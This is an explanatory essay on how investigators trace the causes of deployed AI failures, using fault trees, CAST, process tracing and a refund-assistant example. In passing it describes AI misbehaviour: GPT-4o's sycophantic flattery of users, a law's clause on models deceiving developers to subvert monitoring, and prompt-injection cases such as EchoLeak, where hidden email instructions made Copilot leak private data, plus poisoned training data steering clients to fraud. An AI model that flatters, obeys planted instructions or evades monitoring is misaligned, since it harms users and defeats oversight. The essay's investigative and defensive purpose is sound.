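# Why deployed AI systems fail: case investigation and statistical association with benchmark results

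## What does it mean to explain a deployed AI system's failure?

Some uses of AI systems end in harm, as when a chatbot gives dangerous advice or a driverless car hits a pedestrian. Researchers explain such events in two main ways. They can investigate a single event, using its records to work out how it happened. Or they can compare many systems and look for a measurable property, such as a score on a standard test, that is associated with more or less harm. Engineers, courts, regulators and buyers can use both methods, but explaining one event may not reveal a pattern across systems, and finding a pattern may not explain a particular event. Both methods are also harder because nobody can simply read a modern AI model to find out why it produced a given output.

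### The model and the system around it

In everyday speech, "the AI" can mean either a model or a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters together with their architecture. The parameters, also called weights, are numbers adjusted during training, and the architecture specifies how a computer combines them with an input to produce an output. A system contains at least one model, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that joins the parts. The paper classifies a typical chatbot's weights as part of the model, but not its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives along with the user's messages) or a database from which the system fetches documents. Filters that screen inputs or outputs are a borderline case because some contain trained parameters of their own.

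Explaining harm requires a broad definition of a deployed system, one that covers the model together with its prompts, tools, data, interface, users and operating organisation, in real use. The definition includes people and organisations because they so often contribute to accidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows this idea from aviation, where one standard scheme sorts the causes of an accident into four levels, from the unsafe act up to the influence of the organisation.

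In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers argued that the ability to write sexual content came from the model and that their app only exposed it. The court focused on how they had altered the system prompts, configured the safety constraints and designed the interaction. Sun and colleagues reach the same conclusion as the court. But both sides' factual claims could be true. A model without this ability would have produced no explicit text, and an app with different prompts might have produced far less of it. Which of these counts as the cause depends on whether we choose to compare AlienChat with the same app on a different model or with the same model under different prompts.

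### Failure, incident, harm and misbehaviour

A deployed system fails when it departs from what its makers meant it to do, or from what people could reasonably expect of it. An incident is an event in which a deployed system caused, contributed to or nearly caused harm. A failure isn't always an incident. For example, a medical assistant that suggests a wrong dose in an exercise with no patient has failed without putting anyone at risk. An incident can also happen without a malfunction, as when a fraudster uses a voice-cloning tool to empty a pensioner's account. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, coders therefore judge the use that led to the harm, regardless of whether the system worked.

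Official definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include events in which harm was only possible. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* reserves "incident" for events that led to actual harm and uses "hazard" for those that could plausibly lead to it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, is broader. Its guide, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), includes any alleged harm or near harm that implicates an AI system, and notes that the database does not settle whether each allegation is true. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares such definitions with recent laws. The EU's AI Act requires realised harm for a "serious incident". Under California's SB 53, a developer must also report a frontier model that deceives the developer to subvert its monitoring, if this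 happens outside a test for such behaviour and materially raises catastrophic risk. Whether an event counts as an incident can therefore depend on the definition used. Including near misses seems right for anyone looking for causes, because a near miss and an accident may have the same origin and differ only in luck.

A model's misbehaviour rate is the share of its test responses that a fixed grading procedure marks as undesired, whether or not anyone was harmed. If graders mark 30 of 1,000 responses, the rate is 3%. How many people the model will hurt once deployed depends on who uses it, what they use it for, and what checks are applied to its output before it can affect anyone.

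### Two questions about cause

Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, introduce the central distinction, between general and specific causation, with a lawsuit. More than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them type 2 diabetes. To win, they had to establish first that Lipitor can cause diabetes (general causation) and then that it did so in the particular woman (specific causation). The court found that the plaintiffs had not established general causation for daily doses of 10, 20 or 40 milligrams, though it was willing to consider it for 80. They also had not established specific causation in the two individual cases selected for close attention, and Pfizer won.

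Statisticians distinguish general questions about the effects of causes from specific questions about the causes of effects. Whether coding agents with write access to live databases delete data more often than agents without it is a general question. Why a particular agent deleted a customer's database on Tuesday is a specific one. Knowing for certain that agents with write access delete data more often would not settle why this agent did, since it may have been following a badly worded instruction that would have done the damage anyway. A complete account of Tuesday's deletion also would not show how often such deletions happen. The problem is familiar to courts from medical cases, where epidemiologists can testify only about groups. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) calls the relevance of such testimony to any individual case "at best indirect".

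### Compared with what?

Both questions rely on the same idea of a cause. Calling something a cause means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Courts do this with the "but for" test, asking whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's act. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) gives the idea a simple notation that carries over easily to AI.

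Suppose an operator gives its chatbot a new system prompt, and a conversation then ends in harm. Let Y be 1 if the conversation ends in harm and 0 if not. Y(new) is the outcome under the new prompt, and Y(old) is the outcome the same conversation would have had under the old one. The causal effect of the change on this conversation is Y(new) − Y(old). Investigators know that Y(new) is 1, so the new prompt made the difference if Y(old) is 0; otherwise, the conversation would have ended in harm anyway. But nobody can observe Y(old), even with more data of the same kind, because the conversation took place under the new prompt. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

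An investigator also has to decide what "otherwise" means. Dawid and Musio ask whether a woman who took 80 milligrams of Lipitor for three years should be compared with herself on no Lipitor, on 40 milligrams, or on 80 milligrams for two years. Each comparison is a different question and may have a different answer. An AI failure allows at least as many comparisons. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI attributed to a modification of the system prompt. The cause is the modification if the comparison is with the unmodified prompt, but it is a missing check if the comparison is with a company where a second person must approve every such edit. The two explanations are compatible, so an investigator who reports only one has made a choice that the evidence did not require.

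Holland describes two ways around the Fundamental Problem, and each corresponds to a style of research on AI. The "scientific" way is to assume that a thing behaves the same each time. For example, someone who flicks a light switch on and off can reasonably believe they have seen both outcomes, unless the light has been flickering by itself. Engineers rely on the same assumption when they use replay, which means running a model again on the recorded inputs with one element altered. But AI systems can respond differently to the same inputs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists the reasons: models generate words partly at random, providers update them without notice, and the databases they draw on keep changing.

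The "statistical" approach estimates an average effect instead of explaining a single event. Say the operator randomly assigns 1,000 conversations to each prompt, and 10 end in harm under the new prompt against 4 under the old. The average effect is then about 6 extra harms per thousand conversations. Even setting aside that chance alone could produce a gap of that size, the experiment can't show which of the ten harms the new prompt caused. It caused six of them if it never prevented a harm that the old prompt would have allowed, and all ten if it prevented every such harm. The totals are consistent with both possibilities. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) shows that even the best possible data on the effects of causes usually only narrow the answer for a single case to a range.

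### Case analysis and statistical association

Sidhu and colleagues divide the study of AI incidents along similar lines. Single-incident causal analysis reconstructs what happened in one event and why, while cross-incident analysis looks for patterns, recurring contributors and emerging risks across a collection of incidents.

Case analysis explains a single failure by reconstructing the chain of causes that led to it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version flattered users so much that the company itself described it as sycophantic. After reviewing its changes, OpenAI hypothesized that several adjustments to training, each of which had looked beneficial alone, "may have played a part in tipping the scales" in combination, as Ezell and colleagues recount. This explanation was tentative even though OpenAI owned the model and had made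 the changes itself.

A statistical association is a pattern across many systems or uses in which one quantity varies with another. It overlaps only partly with cross-incident analysis, because a collection of incidents contains only failures and near-failures, and a claim about rates also requires data on uses without incident.

The quantity of most interest here is a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, ranked the models on each, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed for every pair of benchmarks. Benchmarks that shared a safety label often agreed only weakly. For example, BBQ is a test of social bias, and often the only bias test that companies report for a new commercial model. Its accuracy rankings were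 closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. On this evidence, BBQ accuracy may largely measure reasoning, which calls into question its construct validity, meaning whether it measures the property it is named for.

These are associations between one test and another. To learn about harm, researchers would have to replace one of the two test scores with the rate of harm in actual use, which is much harder to get. Desai and colleagues also gave the models single questions with no follow-up and left out benchmarks that need a longer exchange, whereas a deployed system may hold long conversations and have tools and an operator's prompt. Even if scores are associated with harm, the cause must be some property that the score reflects, or a third factor that affects both, because the score itself doesn't cause harm. For example, a developer who trained a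 model on the answers to a test would raise its score but might leave its behavior elsewhere unchanged.

### What makes a model opaque

A model is opaque when people cannot establish from its workings why it produced a given output. Models are often opaque because many companies sell access to them but keep the weights and training data secret. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) describes such models as black boxes. Investigators' access ranges from everything to the outputs alone.

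Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders run it and inspect its internal states. But *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that answering questions about how the training data affected the model's behaviour often requires the data or intermediate versions of the model. The weights are also a very long list of numbers, so investigators still have to work out why the model behaved as it did.

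AI has recently begun to narrow this gap for small networks. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) recounts that MIT researchers found GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could tell what task each of several small networks had learned from its raw weights. But *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a test in which Astra, working without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably and did worse at 3,457. The largest open model that Desai and colleagues ran has 685 billion parameters, roughly 200 million times as many as the larger networks in that test. Knowing what a network learned to do is also far from knowing why it gave a particular answer to a particular person. Explanations for large models therefore have to come mostly from experiments and from records of what the system did.

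### What the explanation is for

How much proof an explanation needs depends on who wants it. Sidhu and colleagues treat preventing the next incident as the main goal of incident analysis. For that goal, investigators only need to find a feasible change that would make a recurrence less likely. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a web page with hidden malicious instructions and sends a user's private information to a stranger. The developer could clean the agent's inputs better, or someone could block the agent from such sites. Both gaps can be closed without deciding which was the "real" cause. Prevention is a question about the effects of causes, even when a single event prompts it, and an investigator can be somewhat wrong about the event and still recommend a useful repair.

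Assigning responsibility for a failure requires stronger evidence than preventing a repeat. Dehghantanha and Homayoun hold that forensic findings must survive challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute, so investigators must document custody of the evidence and produce results that others can reproduce. They imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and finally triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the assistant's document store, hidden instructions in something it read, a model update, or weak checks on its power to move money. To prevent a repeat, the firm and its supplier could guard against all five without knowing which one caused the failure. A judge dividing the losses between them has to know, because different companies may well be responsible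 for the training data and the payment checks.

A buyer choosing between models usually has no past event to explain. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) notes that benchmark scores already shape procurement guidelines, so buyers are in effect relying on an association between scores and later trouble. An association is enough for some purposes, such as pricing insurance for a system already in use, where a score that predicts claims is useful whatever the reason. But a buyer needs to know what would change if it picked one model over another, and an association can mislead it about that. Dawid and Musio describe a doctor who gives one of two equally good treatments to the sicker patients, which makes that treatment look worse. Similarly, if organisations gave their riskiest work to the highest-scoring models, high scores would be associated with more harm, even if those models were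 the safer choice for any given job.

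## How is the cause of a single failure traced?

Suppose a clothing shop runs a support assistant, a language model that looks up pages in the shop's document store and uses them to answer questions. A customer asks about returning a coat, and the assistant tells her she has 60 days, but the shop allows only 30. She brings the coat back on day 45, the shop turns her away, and she complains. In a real case like this, investigators would state what failed, save the records, put the events in order, list the possible causes, test them against the evidence, and decide when to stop.

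### Stating the failure and saving the records

An investigator needs a specific description of the failure, such as "on 3 March the assistant promised 60 days when the shop allowed 30". "The assistant gave a bad answer" is too vague to investigate. The shop's refusal to honour the promise also hurt the customer, but the investigator should treat it as a separate event, because a manager made that decision and examining the language model won't explain why.

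Starting from the failure also makes it easier to agree on what needs explaining. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) notes that people can argue endlessly about whether a new aircraft is a success, since it may fly fast but carry less than its designers hoped, whereas nobody disputes that a crash is a failure. A wrong number of days is also fairly easy to recognize as a failure, but if the complaint were an "unhelpful" answer, investigators would need to settle what the shop expected before they could explain what went wrong.

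The investigator next needs records, which may already have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. The coat came back on day 45, so unless the shop kept its own copy, a 30-day log of the conversation would have been deleted two weeks before anyone knew there was a problem.

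Investigators would want the model's full input (the system prompt, the customer's messages and any retrieved pages), its full output, its exact version and its settings. They would also want a copy of the document store as it stood on 3 March. Someone will probably clean up the store as soon as the complaint arrives, which could destroy the best evidence of what the assistant had read.

Once the records are safe, investigators can build a timeline of when the shop last changed its refund policy, when it last refreshed the store, when the provider last updated the model, and when the customer asked. The order of events can rule out some causes. For example, a model update on 5 March can't have caused an answer on 3 March. An update on 2 March could have caused it, but the order alone doesn't prove that, because the timing might be a coincidence.

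### Where the causes can lie

Ezell and colleagues' checklist for AI agents sorts the possible causes of a failure into three groups. One group is system factors, which stay the same from one use to the next. These include the training data, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that assembles the model's inputs, connects it to tools and runs any filters. Another is contextual factors, which belong to the particular use, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a misleading web page. In one of their examples, a support agent normally looks up a customer's order history, but gives generic advice whenever a limit on database requests blocks the lookup.

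Cognitive errors are flaws in the agent's observation, understanding, decision-making or action as it carried out the task. A coding assistant that is adding payments to a website might overlook existing code, or fail to understand that a subscription requires repeated billing. It might build its own card form when a safer ready-made one was available, or write the right code but leave out the error handling. Ezell and colleagues use these labels to describe behaviour, without assuming that the agent has a humanlike mind.

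They also match each group of causes to the records that could reveal it.

| Group | Examples | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding | System prompts, scaffolding logs, system documentation, change logs |
| Contextual factors | Unclear task, faulty tools, poor or malicious information | User prompts, retrieved material, tool versions, tool errors |
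| Cognitive errors | Overlooking, misreading, choosing badly, acting wrongly | The model's written reasoning, its responses and actions |

The model's written reasoning and its responses can provide evidence about causes in all three groups. A sentence such as "the policy page says 60 days" could mean that the page contains the error or that the model misread it. But models don't always write down the reasoning that produced their answers, so such a sentence is a lead for investigators to check against the retrieved pages.

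The third group, cognitive errors, seems to explain the least. Saying that the assistant "failed to notice that the page was out of date" mostly restates the failure. Ezell and colleagues treat cognitive errors as the last step before the incident, produced by system and contextual factors, so the label is most useful when it leads an investigator to ask what about this page or this model made the oversight likely.

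Ezell and colleagues applied the checklist to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, using public information. Researchers had found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data even if the user did nothing. Ezell and colleagues could identify a contextual factor (the email) and a system factor (scaffolding that failed to catch either the malicious input or the leak). They could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own, or had recognised that they came from someone else and obeyed anyway. These two possibilities might call for different repairs. Investigators would need the logs and the model's written reasoning to choose between them, and Microsoft had not published either.

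### Fault trees

Engineers use fault trees to show how possible causes combine, which a list of them doesn't show. The analyst starts with an unwanted "top event" and works backwards to the faults that could have produced it, joining them with logical gates. An OR gate passes the failure upwards if any of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate does so only if all of them occur.

In the coat case, the top event is that a customer receives a false refund rule. For this to happen, the model must produce a false rule and no check may stop it. The model could produce one by relying on an out-of-date page (A) or by making it up (B). If C is the absence or failure of a check, the tree is:

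top event = (A OR B) AND C

A minimal cut set is a combination of faults that is just enough to cause the top event. This tree has two, {A, C} and {B, C}. A cut set with one member is a single point of failure, as IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains. This tree has no single point of failure, but C is in both sets, so a working check would have protected the customer whether the model had read an old page or invented the rule.

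NASA warns about cut sets whose members share a weakness, such as two identical valves with the same manufacturing defect. An AI system can easily have this problem. If the shop's check is a second copy of the same model reading the same out-of-date page, it will probably approve the false rule. A would then cause C, and the check would add no protection.

Fault trees have two limits that matter more for language models than for valves. A tree contains only the faults the analyst judged realistic, so it will omit hidden instructions in a web page if the analyst never thought of them. It also treats each event as either happening or not, which makes partial failures hard to represent. NASA acknowledges this difficulty even for a valve that opens partway, and a chatbot's answer about returning clothes can be right about the receipt, wrong about the deadline and ambiguous about worn items.

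### CAST

A fault tree can include a human error as one of its events, but it has no obvious place for the reasons the error seemed sensible at the time. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is a method for finding those reasons. It treats an accident as a failure of control. Each controller, whether a person, a team or a piece of software, acts on a process, receives feedback about it, and relies on a mental model of the process's state. Harm becomes likely when the model is wrong or the feedback is missing.

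In the procedure from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, investigators first name the hazard and the safety constraint that should have prevented it. They then start from the physical events and work outwards through the organisation. For every controller, they ask what it was responsible for, what unsafe action it took or omitted, what it wrongly believed, and why that belief was reasonable in the circumstances.

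The lecture's main example is Comair flight 5191, which crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 after taking off from a runway too short for it. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. The pilots believed they were on runway 22 when they were on runway 26, and they had not compared their compass with the runway's heading. A traditional inquiry might have stopped at pilot error, but Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot who analysed the crash with CAST, went on to look for what had contributed to the error. Construction had changed the taxi route, and the pilots' chart showed the old one. The airport had faxed a local notice to Comair, but the airline's procedures left it out of the crew's papers. One tired controller was handling both tower and radar. The aviation authority wanted two people for those jobs but had said so only verbally, and the local facility took this as a preference.

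Each of these findings suggests a repair that investigators would miss if they concluded only that "the pilots should have checked." Some seem much less certain to be causes than others. The analysis lists Comair's bankruptcy as context because pilots were stressed about money and often talked about it, and the crew had chatted for 40 seconds when the rules allowed them to discuss only the flight. But a crew at a prosperous airline might have chatted too, about something else. CAST is good at finding conditions that may have contributed, but investigators still have to ask whether each one made the accident more likely.

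### Two accounts of Google's misnamed cities

Google Maps users noticed the word "(balance)" beside the names of some American cities. The word came from US census data, which lists Indianapolis as "Indianapolis city (balance)". The failure involved map data rather than a language model, but it is a rare case in which staff at one company analysed the same failure by two methods. *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026) describes both.

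The first was a root cause analysis, the standard practice at Google, which follows the chain of events back to one or more faults that the company can fix. It found that the tool for evaluating new data couldn't detect wrong city names, and that the policy for importing data didn't specify which states to sample, so the evaluators missed the ones with errors. The proposed fixes included flagging unusual characters, blocking large datasets with naming problems, and checking prominent cities such as Indianapolis and Nashville.

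Six of the 50 states had misnamed cities. A random sample of four states would have missed all six about 59% of the time, and the evaluators would have needed to sample 16 states to reduce that chance below 10%. So a rule that only required random sampling might not have prevented the incident. Checking Indianapolis and Nashville by name would catch this error if it came back, but that check was designed by people who already knew where the error was.

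Barroso used CAST to examine why the policy had seemed good enough. The import team believed it would catch any problem, because errors in earlier datasets had been spread evenly and checking a few states was enough to judge the rest. But this was the first time the team had imported census data with city information, and the errors were concentrated in a few places. Barroso also examined why the engineers were slow to undo the import. They didn't know how widespread the problem was, and the division of responsibility between them and the import team was unclear.

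The two analyses nearly contradict each other about the response to the failure. In Barroso's 2025 version of *The Case of the Misnamed Cities*, the root cause analysis lists "quick rollback" among the things that went well, while the CAST analysis attributes the delay in the fix to engineering. Both may be right if the rollback started late but then went quickly. Someone who read only the root cause analysis would have had no reason to look at how the teams divided the work.

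Barroso concludes that CAST produced much better lessons and recommendations, and describes root cause analysis as "technical only". That seems too harsh, given that a missing sampling policy is an organisational failing and one of the proposed fixes was a new review team. Barroso is also an advocate of CAST. The comparison is good evidence that the choice of method changes the findings. It's weak evidence that CAST's findings prevent more incidents, since Barroso doesn't report how often similar errors occurred after either set of repairs. (Other researchers have applied CAST to 100 AI incidents, a study that belongs with the evidence from many cases.)

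### Testing rival causes

Unlike these other methods, process tracing lets investigators judge, at least in principle, how strongly the evidence favours one account over another. Political scientists developed it to explain events that nobody can rerun, such as the end of the Cold War. Investigators write down rival accounts of what happened, work out what traces each would have left, and look for those traces.

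Dowding's *Process Tracing* describes four kinds of test, which the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named. An account must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing doesn't prove much. For example, a murder suspect must have been in the right city, but so were many other people. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an account, but failing one doesn't rule it out. A suspect found holding the gun just after the shot is probably guilty, while a suspect without one may have thrown it away. A "doubly decisive" test confirms one account and eliminates its rivals, and a "straw in the wind" test only makes an account somewhat more or less likely.

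The coat case has two main possible causes. Either the assistant retrieved an out-of-date page that still listed 60 days, or the model made the rule up. A hoop test for the first explanation is whether such a page was in the document store on 3 March. If it wasn't, that explanation is ruled out. Finding one would leave the explanation possible but unproven, because the store may have been full of old pages that the assistant never used. A smoking gun would be a log showing that the assistant retrieved the page and then repeated an odd phrase found nowhere else. Not finding such a log would prove little if the provider had deleted it after 30 days.

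Suppose the page was in the store, the log is gone, and the investigators now think the two accounts equally likely. They still have the customer's screenshot, and the number in it matches the old page exactly. They judge that this match would be 90% likely if the assistant had used the page, allowing for the chance that it garbled the number. If the assistant had made up the rule, they judge that the match would be 10% likely, since it could as easily have given 14 days or 90.

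Bayes' theorem turns these judgements into a probability. Let S be the account with the stale page, F the account with fabrication, and E the matching number. Then:

P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) / [P(E | S) × P(S) + P(E | F) × P(F)]

= (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

The evidence is nine times as likely under S as under F, so it multiplies the odds of S by nine, from 1:1 to 9:1. The stale page is now 90% likely to be the source.

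The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If the investigators had first given the stale page a 10% chance, perhaps because the shop rarely left old pages in the store, the same evidence would have raised it only to 50%. The list of possible causes matters as much. An employee might also have put a 60-day holiday offer in the system prompt and later deleted it. If the three accounts start out equally likely and the matching number is 90% likely under this one too, the stale page falls to 47%, the same as the prompt, and fabrication has about 5%. The screenshot is still good evidence against fabrication, but it can't distinguish between two accounts that make the same number equally likely.

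A second clue that was independent of the first and also nine times as likely under S would raise the probability from 90% to almost 99%. But suppose the old page and the screenshot both also require a receipt. Most shops require receipts, so a model inventing a refund rule might well have added the same condition, and this match should not count as another factor of nine.

Dowding objects that this is only a metaphor for careful judgement unless someone measures the probabilities. The objection is fair for most historical cases, and for the 90% and 10% here, which are invented. But investigators of AI failures can sometimes measure the probabilities by replaying the case many times, with and without the old page, and counting how often the assistant says 60 days.

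A deeper objection is that traces can show that each event happened without showing that one caused the next. *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case* (Wang, 2026) takes this objection from the philosopher Rosa Runhardt. Her example is a study of the Second Chechen War, which documented that foreign fighters arrived, that training camps followed, and that insurgents later turned to suicide bombing. The study didn't establish what the insurgents would have done without the camps. Similarly, a log could prove that the assistant had retrieved the old page, but the model's answer might still have been 60 days without it.

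Runhardt's remedy is to compare the case with similar ones in which the suspected cause was absent. Wang replies that a single case can also contain evidence of the causal link, because different causes tend to leave different details in the outcome. If the old page caused the answer, the answer should match its number and perhaps its wording. Wang presents this as a partial solution, and it relies on background knowledge about what models say when they have no page to copy. Even so, the screenshot is worth having because the answer's details are evidence of where it came from, while the contents of the document store show only where it could have come from.

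### Weak points and replies

The most familiar danger is hindsight. Once investigators know which page was wrong, it seems obvious that someone should have removed it. MIT OpenCourseWare recommends assuming that nobody comes to work to do a bad job, and asking why people's actions made sense to them at the time. For a model, the nearest equivalent is to examine exactly what it received. If the assistant had two undated pages with different deadlines, its choice is much easier to understand. Investigators can also look at days when nothing went wrong. If the assistant had retrieved the old page in 400 earlier conversations and misquoted the rule in only two, something besides the page must have contributed to the failure on 3 March.

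Dowding describes a related bias, "the honest detective's problem". Once the police have a prime suspect, it is efficient for them to look for evidence against that person, which makes even honest officers less likely to find evidence against anyone else. Investigators of an AI failure can reduce this risk by searching equally hard for evidence for each explanation they are considering, and by writing down what each one predicts before they open the logs. These steps don't help if nobody has thought of the true cause, which is one reason never to report 100% confidence in an explanation.

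The choice of where to stop is harder to defend, because each cause has causes of its own. The assistant used an old page because nobody had deleted it, nobody had deleted it because no one was responsible for the store, no one was responsible because the shop had cut staff, and so on. Barroso lists reasons why investigators stop where they do, and few have much to do with causation: the event is familiar, it explains things simply, something can be done about it, the trail leads to a person, the information runs out, or the answer is politically acceptable. Stopping early is a known fault in safety work. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a European guide for safety investigators, lists analyses that "stop at direct causes" among the symptoms of a failure to learn.

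Evidence usually gets thinner as investigators trace a failure further back. The shop can check whether it deleted a page, but would have trouble showing that staff cuts led to the mistake. A reasonable rule is to stop when no record that investigators could realistically obtain would change what they recommend. The shop might therefore stop at "nobody owns the document store", while a court might need to know who had agreed to own it. In fault trees, analysts mark a cause they chose not to pursue as "undeveloped", so that readers don't assume there was nothing more to find.

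Sometimes a failure has several causes, each of which would have been enough. Suppose the old page and the system prompt both promised 60 days, and the assistant would have repeated the rule from either. The customer would still have heard 60 days if only one of them had been missing, so the "but for" test counts neither as a cause, which can't be right. Dowding mentions a test from legal theory that handles this better, in which something is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The page and the prompt each meet this test, because either one together with the missing check was enough to produce the failure, and the missing check alone was not.

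The shop should therefore correct both sources, though a court would still have to divide the blame. Wang's argument suggests that details of the answer might help, for example if only one source mentioned original packaging and the assistant did too. If the sources were identically worded, there may be no evidence to separate them, and the investigators should say so.

Investigators can still disagree when they share a method. Barroso applied CAST to the misnamed cities and presented the results twice, a year apart. According to the 2025 talk, the engineers expected a rollback to be slow and manual fixes to be quick. According to the 2026 talk, they believed that the dataset didn't need a rollback. The first account suggests making rollbacks faster, while the second suggests giving engineers better information about the size of the problem. Perhaps Barroso learned more between the talks,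 or simplified the story for a new audience. Claims about what people were thinking are among the least reliable findings in any investigation, and interviews soon after the event would make them more reliable.

Some disagreements are only apparent, because the explanations answer different questions, as in the Grok case. When a disagreement is real, the Bayesian form at least helps locate it. If one investigator starts by giving the stale page a 50% chance and another starts at 10%, the first clue moves them to 90% and 50%. A second, independent clue of the same strength moves them to almost 99% and 90%, so good evidence brings their estimates closer together. It won't if they disagree about the evidence itself, for example if one thinks a model would almost never invent "60 days" and the other thinks it often would. An experiment on the assistant might settle that disagreement, though more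 clues of the same kind will not, if the shop and its supplier still have the same version to test.

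## What can be proved when the model's workings are hidden?

The shop can settle the argument about its assistant by experiment only if it still has what the experiment requires. It rents the model from a supplier and has never seen the weights. The customer has only her screenshot. The evidence each side has determines what it can prove, and much of that doesn't require looking inside the model.

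### Three levels of access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigators by how much access they have. White-box access means having the model's weights, its training data and the records of how its developer trained it. Grey-box access means having the deployment's logs, system prompts, document store and records of any tools the system used, but not the model itself. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider this the most common level in practice, and it is usually what a firm has when it deploys another company's model. Black-box access means having only inputs, outputs and timing. The coat case involves one party at each level.

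| Party | Holds | Can establish | Cannot establish alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier (white-box) | Weights, training data, change records | Whether the model changed, and which training data may have shaped the answer | What the shop's document store contained on 3 March |
| Shop (grey-box) | Prompts, logs, document store | Whether the old page reached the model, and whether removing it changes the answer | Why training left the model prone to repeat old pages |
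| Customer (black-box) | A screenshot, and the ability to ask again | That the assistant promised 60 days, and whether it still does | Whether the page, the prompt or the model was at fault |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun examine their imagined case, in which a financial firm's assistant steered clients towards a fraudulent product, at all three levels. The model's provider links the steering to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm finds that a suspicious entry in its document store doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, and that its payment checks ran as configured, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator can show that the assistant repeatedly behaved harmfully, but not why, and has low confidence in any cause.

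That ranking seems too simple. Access is often incomplete, as they acknowledge, and an investigator may have weights without logs or logs without system prompts. Who is best placed to investigate also depends on the question. To test whether the old page caused the 60-day answer, the shop can remove the page and see what happens. This is better evidence than anything the supplier could find in the weights without a copy of that page. Even full access doesn't guarantee a firm answer, as OpenAI's tentative account of GPT-4o's sycophancy showed.

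The evidence that disappears fastest, such as the full text a model received, often survives only if someone decided in advance to keep it. Weights and training data last much longer, but they usually stay with the developer, so the people who first notice a harm often have the least access to the evidence that could explain it.

### A faulty model or a faulty input?

A model's answer depends on its weights and on everything in its input, and an outsider usually sees only part of that input. A customer knows what she asked, but not which pages the assistant retrieved or what instructions the system prompt contained. The answer she got could have come from a reliable model that received an old page or from an unreliable model that received the right one.

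If she asks the assistant the same question 50 times and it answers "60 days" every time, a random invention is unlikely. But the number could still come from an old page, from the system prompt, or from the model's training data, if the shop's website once advertised a 60-day policy. To find out which, someone would have to change one of these while holding the others fixed, and she can't change any of them. The supplier may also have updated the model since March, in which case she is testing a different one.

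*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much the missing inputs matter. Chen and colleagues examined 184 failed runs from Who&When, a benchmark introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark's logs contain what each AI agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the runs, developers could not reliably tell from these logs where the failure began. They then built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures with complete records. An AI tool that searched the complete records found the decisive step 30% of the time, compared with 17% when the inputs and the description of the system were hidden.

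These were developers' test runs, so the percentages may not apply to customer complaints. But the tool and the failures were the same in both conditions, which makes it fairly clear that the missing records caused the drop.

### Who can get the records

An investigator who lacks records can sometimes rely on the law. The EU's AI Act focuses on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to log events automatically. Article 19, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A 30-day deletion policy like the one that could have erased the coat conversation would breach that rule.

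Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten days if someone died and two for some other grave incidents. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This would include cleaning up a document store after a complaint.

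Besides reading the report, authorities can get full access under Article 74 (also in Mishcon de Reya's copy) to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and test data, where their task requires it. They can see source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies with the law, and only after other tests and audits under Article 74 have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. All these rights belong to authorities, and none of these articles gives the person harmed access to the logs.

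Most of this is not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A shop's refund assistant is also very unlikely to count as high-risk, so these articles would not help the customer with the coat even then.

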